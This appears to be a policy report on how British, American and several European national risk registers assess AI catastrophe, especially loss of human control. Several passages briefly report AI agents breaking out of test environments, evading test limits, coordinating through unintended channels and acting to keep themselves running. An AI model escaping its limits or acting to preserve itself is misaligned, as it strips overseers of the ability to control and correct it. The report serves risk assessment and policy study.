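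The government's preparations now reflect this. It has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents that involve AI agents. In October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) described a major agent incident as one that could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The Cabinet Office also said that ministers would consider using the regime around a cyber security bill to protect essential services from loss of control. It described loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight, which is a start on the definition the MP had asked for in February. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI.

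The government has not published a reason for treating loss of control specifically as chronic. The closest explanation is Jarvis's remark that officials choose the register's scenarios to inform emergency preparedness. A scenario is useful to planners only if someone could respond to it, and that may not be possible after a permanent loss of control.

A score would also be very uncertain. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. A department that used the register's five-year period for accidents would have to judge systems far more capable than any it could test.

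Those objections are weaker for a serious incident that people could still contain, such as a group of AI agents spreading through hospital or power company networks. Emergency planners could prepare for that much as they would for a cyber attack. The officials building the new response capability will also have to decide how large and how fast an incident it should be able to handle. Those decisions will supply much of the content of a reasonable worst-case scenario, whether or not it enters the national register.

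## How does the United States assess and list AI catastrophe?

In 2022, Congress ordered an assessment of catastrophic risks, which the US government has since commissioned and published. The assessment covers AI, including the loss of human control. The government is also building a national risk register, which President Trump ordered in March 2025. The principles the White House set out for the register in June 2026 would probably keep AI catastrophe off it.

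### What Congress asked for

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 with bipartisan support. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Both definitions are based on the severity of the possible harm and set no minimum probability.

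The Act made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing these risks over the next 30 years. It named six sources of risk: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The department gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the centre's report, reviews the unclassified research on all six.

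Congress wanted catastrophic scenarios identified even if they might be very unlikely, whereas British departments leave highly unlikely versions of a danger out of their scenarios. Congress wanted estimates of likelihood only where these were feasible and credible, and it also asked whether each risk would grow over the next decade.

Willis and colleagues judged consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and reduced human capability. The lowest step on their death scale is "millions or fewer", whereas Britain's top impact score starts just above 1,000 deaths. Reduced human capability means losing basic elements of well-being, such as bodily health or control over one's surroundings. The team included it because they thought a catastrophe could kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt. Their scheme could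 therefore count a lasting loss of human control over AI as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

### How AI compares with the other five hazards

Willis and colleagues summarised each hazard by its gravest consequence, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence.

| Hazard | Gravest consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks, destabilises society, may disempower humanity | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
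| Asteroid or comet | Possible extinction of humans and many other species | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions killed directly, billions indirectly | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Robust temperature forecasts for the near term, weaker for later decades |
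| Severe pandemic | Mass illness and death | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
| Supervolcano | Damage to the environment and ecosystems | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur, limited on when and where |

An analyst could put the frequencies of asteroid impacts and supereruptions straight into a calculation. Over the Act's 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2 per cent and that of a globally devastating impact is about three in a million. Willis and colleagues considered the evidence on these two hazards good enough to call a catastrophe very unlikely, but thought the other four could not be reliably assessed.

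AI is therefore one of several dangers that researchers cannot reliably measure, though the evidence for AI is the thinnest. The probability of nuclear war is disputed, but the weapons' effects are known from the bombing of two cities and from many tests. For AI, the assessment found little evidence about either likelihood or consequences. It is also inconsistent about the trend, because its summary says that uncertainty makes it hard to judge how the risk will change, while a table near the end marks the risk as increasing.

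### Storylines instead of probabilities

Willis and colleagues expected readers to look for probabilities, and explained that these were not the main product partly because there was little evidence. AI risk is entirely novel, and they doubted that even structured methods for collecting expert opinion would work well for it. They said they would have low confidence in a probability from any source for the foreseeable future.

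Their other reason applies even to hazards with decent records. People usually multiply probability by consequence to compare risks, but these six arise from very different processes. Supervolcanoes erupted long before there were humans, pandemics have changed with air travel and biotechnology, and AI risk comes from people pursuing goals they think beneficial. The researchers thought a single number for each would hide more than it showed.

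They used storylines instead, which trace how a danger could arise, how it would cause harm and where someone could interrupt it. Analysts can then separate the steps they understand from those they do not, and test proposed safeguards against several versions of events.

Willis and colleagues illustrate the approach with a solar storm that threatens the electricity grid. At the start of the chain, people could rely less on electricity. Further along, engineers could harden the equipment or install controls that shut the grid down after a warning. Stockpiled transformers and small local grids would limit the damage, and stores of food would keep people alive during repairs. A planner can find these options without knowing the yearly chance of a severe storm.

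In the same exercise for AI, the researchers suggested that developers could make a catastrophe less likely by building safer systems or pausing until safety rules are in place. People could interrupt one under way by keeping oversight of high-stakes decisions, monitoring systems after release and retaining the means to roll them back. The researchers listed nothing that would reduce the severity of the effects, and marked response and recovery as "not applicable" because the routes to catastrophe were too poorly defined. British ministers are now funding a programme to respond to incidents involving AI agents, so they take a different view of at least the smaller cases.

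A storyline can show that monitoring AI systems would interrupt a dangerous chain of events, but budget officials cannot use it to judge whether the monitoring is worth $10 million or $10 billion, or to rank AI against pandemics. Willis and colleagues accepted this limitation and recommended a mixture of actions that would hold up across many scenarios instead of a single best plan. They also charted each hazard by geographic reach and quality of evidence. Governments could start ordinary planning for dangers that are regional and well understood, such as small asteroids. Advanced AI that pursues the wrong goals is global and poorly understood, so the team recommended research, international cooperation and planning against a wide range of scenarios.

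### The assessment's verdict on loss of control

Much of the AI chapter is about how AI could amplify other risks. The researchers argue that AI has no physical force of its own but could make nuclear war, pandemics or attacks on infrastructure more likely, either because malicious people use it or because systems fail in ways that are hard to detect and correct.

They were much more sceptical about AI taking control from humanity, which in their view was still a thought experiment. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They added that even if people lost control of a highly capable system, it was unclear how it would then cause a catastrophe.

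This conclusion deserves less weight than the rest of the assessment. The researchers support the 30-year judgement with two references, one on AI consciousness and one on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are real. Neither settles the matter, because a system could escape human control without being conscious or improving in sudden jumps. The judgement also dates from 2024, and AI agents have since broken out of test environments and coordinated through unintended channels. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but they involved steps that the researchers could discuss only hypothetically.

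Elsewhere the researchers note that low confidence means the current understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low. A lack of compelling evidence that AI will take control by 2054 is therefore different from evidence that it will not.

Willis and colleagues did report some estimates from surveys of AI researchers. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 produced a figure of 2 per cent. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. Willis and colleagues used these figures as a guide to opinion in the field and left them out of the likelihood column. The identical answers in 2016 and 2022 could reflect a settled judgement, or a tendency to choose a small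 round number whatever happens to the technology.

### What the Act required next

The assessment was meant to be the first step. The Act also requires FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security to add a strategy to each of the federal government's joint operational plans to protect the health, safety and welfare of civilians after a catastrophe. They must then test the strategy in a national exercise and revise it based on the results.

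It is unclear whether they have done any of this. The assessment came out in late October 2024, days before the election that changed the administration. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all national preparedness and response policies, including the directives behind the plans that the Act required FEMA to supplement. The National Resilience Strategy of June 2026 mentions neither the Act nor the assessment, but an executive strategy cannot repeal an Act of Congress, so the duties remain.

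### The National Risk Register

President Trump's Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), gave the national security adviser 240 days to coordinate a National Risk Register with the director of the Office of Management and Budget. The Office prepares the president's budget and oversees the rules for analysing regulations. The order requires a register that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and the people who use them. Officials must review the register at least every four years.

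Under the order, the numbers are to inform federal budget priorities, investment by states and companies, and the work of the intelligence agencies. Britain's register is a planning tool that does not directly affect funding. If the American register works as the president intends, a danger left out of it could receive less funding.

The register was due in mid-November 2025 and is late. *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report dated 10 March, found that the policy documents the order called for were not available. The resilience strategy, due within 90 days of the order, came out about a year late, on 24 June 2026, as IANS reported in *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026). In the strategy, the White House still described the register as something to implement. It does not appear to have published one since, so nobody outside government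 can say how the register treats AI.

Under the order's wording, an AI-assisted cyber attack on the power grid would fit easily as a malign risk to infrastructure. A biological attack fits less well because its main target would be people, though officials could count those people as users of the systems it disrupted. Loss of control is the hardest to place because it is not natural, and it is malign only if that word can describe an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. A strict reading would exclude all accidents.

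The strategy narrows the scope further by calling for "realistic assessments" and rejecting speculative scenarios, though the White House may have had projections of extreme climate change in mind as much as AI. The strategy does not list AI among the hazards and presents it only as an asset. In the foreword, the president celebrates the rapid construction of AI infrastructure, and a later passage recommends "trustworthy U.S. artificial intelligence capabilities" as a way to strengthen resilience.

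The White House presents the change as a move away from the "all-hazards" approach, which resembles Britain's planning for the consequences that many emergencies share. Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), a newsletter for government contractors, interprets the change as directing resources to the most significant risks, which it also describes as those most likely to disrupt critical systems. But a risk can also be significant because its consequences would be enormous, and a register that ranks by probability alone would put AI catastrophe near the bottom on almost any estimate.

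IAEM's *Resilience EO* (2025), a discussion on the forum of the International Association of Emergency Managers, shows emergency managers arguing about the change as soon as the president signed the order. Some welcomed greater local responsibility. Others thought the contrast was false because managers already use risk to decide where to spend money, and one quoted the federal law requiring FEMA to follow a "risk-based, all-hazards strategy". Michael Prasad, who directs a research centre on emergency management, hoped officials would not base the register on past events, because he thought doing so would leave the country unready for complex crises and unable to deal with global catastrophic risks.

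### What other federal documents cover

The intelligence agencies publish a yearly list of threats. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the assessment released in March 2026 gives AI far more prominence than earlier editions did. It treats AI as something that affects every other threat, from China to terrorism, more than as a separate threat. The agencies call it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and report that armed forces have used it in recent conflicts to help choose targets. They also warn that autonomous systems in warfare need careful human engineering before wide use. That warning is the closest the assessment comes to loss of control in Defense One's account, and it concerns weapons, not general-purpose systems that escape their developers. Defense One also reports that the assessment dropped any meaningful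 discussion of AI in disinformation and election interference, which intelligence leaders had stressed in 2024.

In June 2026 the president signed an executive order on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's aims as innovation, stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership. PolicyRisk's summary of the order, *White House Moves to Fast-Track and Shield U.S. AI Development* (2026), lists measures against software vulnerabilities and AI-enabled crime but does not mention loss of control or weapons capable of mass casualties.

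The order gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models and a voluntary scheme under which developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before its planned release. It states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The benchmarks could provide evidence about dangerous abilities, depending on what the agencies choose to measure, but developers can decline to take part and the public will not see the results.

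### The case for leaving speculative scenarios out

The White House's rule makes most sense given that officials will use the register's figures to set budget priorities. Experts disagree so widely about AI catastrophe that its expected loss could be far larger than any other entry's or too small to stand out, depending on whom officials asked. Agencies that wanted more money would have a reason to ask the most alarmed expert.

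Willis and colleagues devoted a chapter of the RAND assessment to AI and were free to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but they declined to. If specialists commissioned to study the danger could not put a number on it, a register that has to quantify risks has good reason to omit it.

The register is for states, companies and citizens as well as the federal government, and the White House wants them to make investments with measurable returns. A county emergency manager can raise a road above the flood level or buy a generator, but can do nothing comparable about loss of control of AI, for which RAND's researchers found no response or recovery measures to list. The federal government can handle such dangers through other channels, such as the classified benchmarks.

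Willis and colleagues quote critics who argue that talk of AI doom draws money and political effort away from harms that AI is already causing, such as unfair decisions and invasions of privacy. The same complaint applies to a register, because officials who spend time on an event that may never happen have less time for hurricanes, which are certain to return.

### The case against

Leaving a risk out of a budget has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and that estimate has no better support than the ones experts give. Officials who reject speculative numbers therefore need another way to account for the risk, or they will be assuming a probability of zero without saying so.

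The rule would also be difficult to apply evenly. Willis and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a person, group or country will start a nuclear war or release smallpox. Yet the president's order requires the register to quantify malign risks, which depend on that kind of human decision. If officials excluded every risk whose likelihood rests on judgement, they would lose much of what the order asks for. They could keep routine cyber attacks, which are common enough to count, but would have to leave out a devastating attack on the whole power grid, even though it plainly belongs in a register of risks to infrastructure. In practice, officials could end up treating only familiar risks as "realistic".

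Two principles in the strategy support including AI catastrophe. The White House says that the federal government should concentrate on events that no state can manage alone, and AI catastrophe is an extreme example. It also says that resilience does not mean preparing for a repeat of the most recent disaster. That principle is hard to follow with a register that lists only dangers with a good historical record, because that record consists of past disasters.

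A register also does not need a probability for every entry. It could have a separate list of severe but unquantified risks, giving for each a storyline, the safeguards along it and early signs for officials to watch for. Analysts could say which steps in the storyline have evidence behind them. For loss of control, they now have direct observations of agents evading test limits, some evidence on what models can and cannot do to keep themselves running, and almost none on whether a determined government would fail to shut such systems down.

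That last gap is a fair reason to keep loss of control out of any numerical ranking, but the register should still include it so that the White House has a regular occasion to check whether the evidence has changed. Officials don't have to review the register until four years after they publish it, and four years ago AI agents had barely begun to do useful work. The classified benchmarks could reveal changes sooner, but only if someone is responsible for passing the results from the agencies that test AI to the officials who keep the register.

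## What do other countries' registers say about AI?

Switzerland, Ireland, Norway and the Netherlands all publish assessments of national dangers, but they handle AI differently. Ireland lists AI as a separate risk but doesn't score it. Swiss officials treat it as a trend that could worsen the hazards they score. Norway's 2019 crisis scenarios and the Dutch security strategy for 2023–2029 both date from before AI agents could do much useful work.

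### Where AI appears

Ireland has two National Risk Assessments. The Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's office, publishes a list of strategic risks for public discussion, while the Department of Defence publishes an assessment that scores possible national emergencies. The first, the Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024*, lists 24 risks without giving a likelihood or impact for any of them. One is "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies", which is grouped with energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

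The matching entry in the Department of the Taoiseach's *National Risk Assessment 2023* (2024) was "Disruptive technology". According to the Irish Examiner's *AI poses significant threat to Irish jobs, says report*, its discussion of AI warned of job losses and of disinformation that could distort markets or cause political instability. Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis lists much the same harms.

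Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection updates its national risk analysis every five years and published the latest edition in February 2026. It covers 44 hazards, three of them new: rockfalls, heavy rain and gas shortages. According to the office's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), officials also dropped the failure of a data centre, which they thought less critical than five years earlier. Five months later, British officials added two data infrastructure risks to their register.

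In the outlook chapter of the office's main report, the *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), officials write that combining AI with robotics and biotechnology brings opportunities and considerable risks. Automated control could make critical infrastructure more resilient, but it could also make systemic failures and targeted cyber attacks more likely. Elsewhere they note that AI and autonomous weapons are changing the nature of war. The closest these passages come to loss of control is a systemic failure of automated infrastructure. *Trend analysis civil protection 2030*, a 2020 study of twelve trends by researchers at ETH Zurich, had already covered AI.

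The Dutch government still relies on its 2023–2029 security strategy and the national risk analysis behind it, which it left in force when it wrote a new international strategy for 2026–2030. More recent Dutch thinking about AI is in other documents, including *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma et al., 2025), a study of AI and national security for Clingendael, an international relations institute in The Hague. The study sketched four futures, set out in Clingendael's *Scenarios for the next three to five years*. In one, the Netherlands misses the "AI boat" while other countries prosper.

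Clingendael's *Taking stock* extrapolates from trends in narrower AI and puts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable and adaptable as people at most tasks, "explicitly outside the scope" of the study. This kept the scenarios close to the evidence, but it also excluded many routes to catastrophe from an exercise that did not need probabilities. A Dutch policy paper from February 2026, *Samen, slimmer, sterker* ("Together, smarter, stronger"), presents AI as strategic infrastructure but does include autonomous systems that are hard to control among the new risks, alongside disinformation and cyber attacks.

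In Norway, three agencies publish yearly assessments, while the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB) looks further ahead. DSB's *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios 2019* covers catastrophic natural events, major accidents and intentional acts. None of those categories is specific to AI, though an AI failure could count as a major accident. Such a failure fits the yearly reports less well. The national security authority's report, NSM (2026), advises organisations on espionage, sabotage, terrorism and hybrid threats, all of which involve a human adversary.

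The table adds the British and American assessments for comparison.

| Country | Edition | Form of AI entry | Loss of control or mass death from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | February 2026 | Trend that affects other hazards | Neither, in the outlook on technology |
| Ireland (Taoiseach) | September 2024 | One of 24 named risks, without a score | Neither, in the list of risks |
| Ireland (Defence) | March 2024 | Not among the top four risks | Neither, among the top four |
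| Netherlands | Analysis behind the 2023–2029 strategy | Separate studies of AI and security | A 2026 policy paper mentions systems that are hard to control |
| Norway | 2019 | No category of its own | Neither, in the stated scope |
| United Kingdom | July 2026 | Chronic risk without a score; worsens scored attacks | Loss of control is in a separate, unpublished register |
| United States | October 2024 (RAND's assessment) | One of six hazards, without a probability | Both, with scepticism about loss of control |

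### Scales for rare events

Swiss officials can distinguish between rare events that would get the same score in Britain. For accidents and natural hazards, experts estimate a return period, the average number of years between such events. The Swiss scale has eight classes, from at least once in 30 years to less than once in 30,000 years. Britain's lowest score covers any event with less than a 0.2 per cent chance of happening in five years, or about once in 2,500 years. That range includes three whole Swiss classes and part of a fourth.

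By RAND's figures, a supereruption and a globally devastating asteroid impact would both score 1 in Britain but fall into different Swiss classes. The asteroid impact would still share the lowest Swiss class with events more than 300 times as frequent.

Switzerland's highest category for deaths starts above 10,000, in a country of about 9 million people. Relative to population, that is about 75 times Britain's threshold of 1,000. Swiss officials also convert 12 kinds of damage, from deaths to lost public confidence, into francs and add them together. They plot the total on a logarithmic scale, so a far larger disaster can appear further along it.

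How well this works for extreme events depends on whether the experts give an exact number of deaths or just choose a class. If they choose the top class, officials enter a standard value of 17,000 deaths. An event that killed everyone in Switzerland would then be recorded at about one five-hundredth of its true death toll.

### Extreme scenarios without scores

Swiss officials describe a significant, a major and an extreme version of every hazard, but score only the major one. The major earthquake has a magnitude of about 6.5 and strikes on a weekday morning in late spring. The extreme one has a magnitude of about 7.0, strikes on a winter night and does damage over a wider area. The officials define an extreme event as one that would be catastrophic for the whole country and is "barely conceivable" there.

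The office says it leaves these extreme versions unscored because their potentially enormous damage could dominate how priorities are set "without offering any concrete benefits for contingency planning". That is a good reason if the purpose is to help a canton decide how many rescue teams to train. But the office also wants the analysis to help authorities decide which risks to reduce first, and prevention may be worth most where the extreme version accounts for most of the expected loss.

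The three-version format would still be useful for AI. A hazard file could describe AI agents disrupting one region's hospitals as the significant version, agents spreading through national infrastructure as the major version, and a lasting loss of control as the extreme version. Officials would have to estimate a return period only for the major version. The extreme version would be on record for later teams to revise, whereas a British department that drops a highly unlikely version leaves no public record of it.

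The selection rules don't rule out such a file. Officials can choose hazards that have caused disasters in Switzerland, hazards that have done major damage abroad, or hazards that merely have the potential to cause an emergency, such as a solar storm or a radiological bomb. In the main report, the office acknowledges that it has no experience or statistics for either example and has to rely on expert estimates, so a lack of records doesn't disqualify a hazard. However, every hazard must fall within the remit of civil protection. A permanent loss of control might not, because emergency services could do little about it, which is also why it fits poorly in Britain's register.

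### Attacks without probabilities

British analysts turn their judgement of an attacker into a percentage likelihood. Swiss analysts think attackers are too unpredictable, and past cases too few, to estimate likelihood reliably, so they score each attack's plausibility from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

The score is the average of two other scores. One covers the attackers' intent and ability, as shown by intelligence and past events. The other covers how feasible the attack would be, technically and in terms of people, money and organisation. For an AI-assisted biological attack, analysts could record which of these factors AI would affect. AI might, for example, reduce the specialist knowledge an attacker needs without making it easier to recruit people or obtain materials.

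The same structure could work for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say it requires ability, tendency and access, and analysts could score each separately, as they do an attacker's abilities and intentions, instead of inventing a percentage. However, an unprecedented danger would lose points for having no past events. The score would also be only a rank, so nobody could use it to calculate an expected loss. They also couldn't use it to weigh AI against floods, because the office plots attacks and accidents on separate charts and warns readers not to compare plausibility with frequency.

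### When experts disagree

Between six and 25 people attend each Swiss workshop. They write down their estimates separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then discuss them, starting with the highest and lowest. If they cannot agree, officials take an average or sometimes the median.

For a deeply uncertain risk, the method of averaging experts' estimates could determine the score. Swiss participants can give likelihood as a number of years, so the two invented experts who put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 100 and one in a million would write 100 and 1,000,000. Those numbers average about 500,000 years, which is in the lowest of the eight classes, but the yearly chances average about one in 200, which is in the third-highest class.

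The Swiss office does not publish the individual estimates, so readers of its chart would see a single point and not the disagreement between them. Britain's chart is better in this respect because it has lines showing uncertainty. In its main report, the Swiss office says it still has difficulty communicating uncertainty and proposes looking at a more detailed way of showing it.

Of the 265 people who contributed to the 2025 analysis, 68 per cent worked in the public sector and 17 (6 per cent) were academics. That mix makes sense for floods and power cuts, which officials and network operators know well. But most of the relevant knowledge about AI catastrophe is in universities, AI companies and a few specialist institutes, so the same mix would leave out many of the people who have studied it.

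After the workshops, officials and experts compare all the hazards and may move a score up or down by no more than one unit. The limit prevents poorly supported changes, but it would also make a badly mistaken first estimate hard to correct at that stage.

### Risks too new to assess

Ireland's Department of Defence assesses risks every three years and places familiar ones on a grid of impact and probability. The top four are a pandemic, a cyber attack, a drug-resistant infection and a disruption to critical supplies. Officials keep emerging risks separate, as "not yet ready for full risk assessment". The *Country case study* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviews this arrangement.

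Irish departments are supposed to watch for signs that a new risk is developing, then recommend whether to move it into the full assessment, keep watching it or remove it. Officials also consider how confident they are in the evidence and what would have to happen for the risk to arise. This is a reasonable way to treat a speculative risk, since it records the danger without requiring a numerical estimate. But one public servant told the OECD that the practice had not become established across departments.

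The OECD saw two further weaknesses. First, each group of experts looks for emerging risks within its own specialism, so no group may take responsibility for a danger that spans several fields. AI catastrophe is a clear example because it involves computing, biology, security and the reliability of public services. Second, the Irish definition describes emerging risks as likely to appear in the medium to long term. Officials may therefore put off assessing new risks for too long, and the OECD warned that they could miss critical ones as a result.

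Waiting for the next list matters more when lists come out late, as Ireland's has. The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026) reported in March that the Department of the Taoiseach, which had produced its assessment almost every year since 2014, published none in 2025, although the government had expected to. The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, said that the 2024 edition "remains valid today" and that his department hoped to produce the next one later in the year. The Irish Times' *No national risk assessment published for more than two years* (2026) found in October that it had still not appeared. Martin has a point that departments continue their own detailed planning whether or not the list comes out, but this is the Irish assessment that names AI, and its entry predates the AI agent incidents of summer 2026.

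The next full Swiss edition is due in 2030, but the office says it will add new hazards to its charts as soon as it has identified and analysed them, so an AI hazard could be added before then.

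## What do critics want changed in the registers?

British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the UK's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of Covid-19, so the pandemic tested how much a top ranking in a national risk register helps a country prepare. Baroness Hallett's first report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Many of the changes critics want come from her report or an earlier one by a House of Lords committee. Neither was mainly about AI, but most of the faults they found could recur in an AI entry.

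### What went wrong before Covid-19

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that a flu pandemic had a 3 per cent chance of happening in any year and could kill 750,000 people. They based the likelihood on the three pandemics of the 20th century. It was a reasonable estimate, since 3 per cent a year is about 14 per cent over five years, which is within the register's current band for its pandemic scenario. But in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Hallett found that officials had made mistakes in choosing the scenarios.

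The UK's 2019 risk assessment had only two scenarios for infectious disease in people. An influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people in the UK, and a new disease of any other kind would kill 200. Officials based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and assumed that basic contact tracing would control the disease. Covid-19's death toll in the UK fell between the two figures.

The expert committee that advised on the smaller scenario had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything worse. The health department used SARS as its worst case anyway, which Hallett called a significant error. She also disagreed with several witnesses and departments who told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to foresee. She said SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had made a pandemic-scale outbreak foreseeable.

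Officials could repeat this mistake in an AI entry by letting cyber attacks, which are frequent enough to count, represent AI risk as a whole, as they let influenza represent pandemics. Loss of control over AI would then get about as little attention as coronaviruses did before 2020.

Hallett also found that officials had planned to cope with a pandemic's effects but not to prevent them. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effects were hard to predict, and planners came to treat the deaths as inevitable. Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought they were right to have a plan for when everything else failed.

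Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, made the same complaint to the prime minister in 2013. He said officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but unevenly for prevention. He raised the issue twice more with the Cabinet Office in 2014.

In its response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that risk assessments should consider prevention. It promised to state the assumptions behind each scenario more clearly, which would help readers interpret the figures but would not require anyone to look for ways to prevent the event. That omission would be serious for a lasting loss of control over AI, because prevention may be all a government can do.

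The Inquiry also asked to see the plans behind the entries. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly said in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The government could not produce a UK-wide plan, and Hallett was not satisfied that one had ever existed. Listing AI catastrophe in a register would therefore not guarantee that anyone had prepared for it.

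### Several scenarios for each risk

The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in 2021 that departments write a range of scenarios for every risk. Hallett agreed, and wanted the range to extend beyond the reasonable worst case. For AI, departments would then keep a record of the extreme scenarios.

A revised register would also make room for less dramatic AI risks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that much strategic thinking about AI has concentrated on human extinction or radical abundance. He thinks a future of frequent, costly accidents is plausible. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who argued that failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are so closely linked that people cannot foresee how faults will interact. The AI accidents Jackson describes would each cost millions to billions of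 dollars, well short of a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel out much of the benefit of using AI.

Officials resisted multiple scenarios because of the work involved. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office secretariat responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" for several pandemic scenarios. She thought it unreasonable to plan for everything that could happen, and preferred to build capabilities that responders could adapt quickly. Her concern about workload is fair, since three scenarios for each of the register's 95 entries would give departments and their reviewers 285 to assess.

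The UK Government accepts that planning should not rest on one scenario, and says its guidance already requires departments to consider several. But it still regards a single plausible and challenging worst case as the right benchmark for building general response capabilities. Scottish ministers acknowledge in their *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response that the NSRA has included multiple scenarios for some risks since 2022. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing how the method should account for multiple scenarios. It plans to start applying the lessons in 2027, six years after the engineers' advice.

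AI should qualify for more than one scenario even under the existing rules, because recovering from an outage caused by faulty AI agents takes different planning from preventing a permanent loss of control.

### Looking further ahead

Until 2019, the UK government kept two classified assessments, one covering domestic emergencies over the next five years and the other covering wider security risks over the next 20. Officials then merged them, and departments now look two to five years ahead. A House of Lords committee concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the process failed to account for long-term risks. When the Lords debated the report in January 2023, Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, interrupted the minister to ask whether the government would look beyond five years (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2023).

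Extending the assessment period from five years to 20 would raise the likelihood scores of many rare dangers, usually by one point, much as the earlier change from one year to five did. The increase would be greater for AI if its danger grew as systems became more capable, because most of the risk might then fall after the first five years.

The drawback of a longer horizon is that the evidence is weaker. Congress asked for a 30-year assessment, and RAND's researchers declined to give a probability for AI. A long horizon also doesn't help when officials have put a danger on another list. Britain's old 20-year assessment did little for pandemic planning because officials generally recorded infectious diseases in the five-year one.

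The government's answer, its separate process for chronic risks, has not solved the problem for AI, since the published analysis omits loss of control.

### Giving likelihood less weight

The Royal Academy of Engineering advised that likelihood "should not be the main driver for prioritisation", because officials cannot assess it with much confidence for every risk. It wanted them to start with how much harm an event would do and how well the country could prevent or withstand it. Hallett also called for planning for unlikely events. The Lords committee had already found a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks, and warned that scoring likelihood and impact could create false confidence.

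The Inquiry also found that in 2014 and 2016 officials left out any risk with less than a one-in-20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019 the cut-off was one in 100,000 over one to two years. The published method for the current register gives no cut-off.

The older rule would have excluded, as too unlikely, an event with slightly less than a one-in-20,000 chance of killing all 67 million people in the UK. The expected loss from that event would be about 3,300 lives, yet the rule could have kept in an industrial accident with an expected loss of two. The rule also could not have settled whether to include AI catastrophe. One expert's estimate of a one-in-100 yearly chance would have been far above the cut-off, while another's estimate of one in a million would have been a tenth of it.

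If likelihood counts for less, officials must rely more on the impact scale, which has no levels above 1,000 deaths. Adding levels would separate a severe accident from a pandemic, and a pandemic from human extinction. The Swiss concern that extreme scenarios would dominate the priorities matters less for a chart that ministers use to decide what to prevent, so the government could add levels to the ministers' version and leave the local planners' version unchanged.

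Readers would also need to see how good the evidence was. The British assessment already rates confidence in each score, and an AI entry could also rate the evidence for each step towards a catastrophe. Before Covid-19, the health department's experts warned about the limits of their estimate, but the scenario based on it, with 200 deaths, left the warning out. A printed rating might have preserved the warning. However, busy readers might take "weak evidence" to mean "unlikely".

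Lord Sedwill, a former cabinet secretary, draws a different lesson from Covid-19. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, he told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act early in the outbreak because it had focused too much on whether the worst case would occur and too little on what was likely to happen. If he is right, putting more emphasis on extreme outcomes could make officials worse at handling ordinary ones. However, his criticism applies to decisions during a crisis, when evidence is arriving daily, and is a weaker objection to studying extreme outcomes beforehand.

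### Assessing weaknesses instead of named causes

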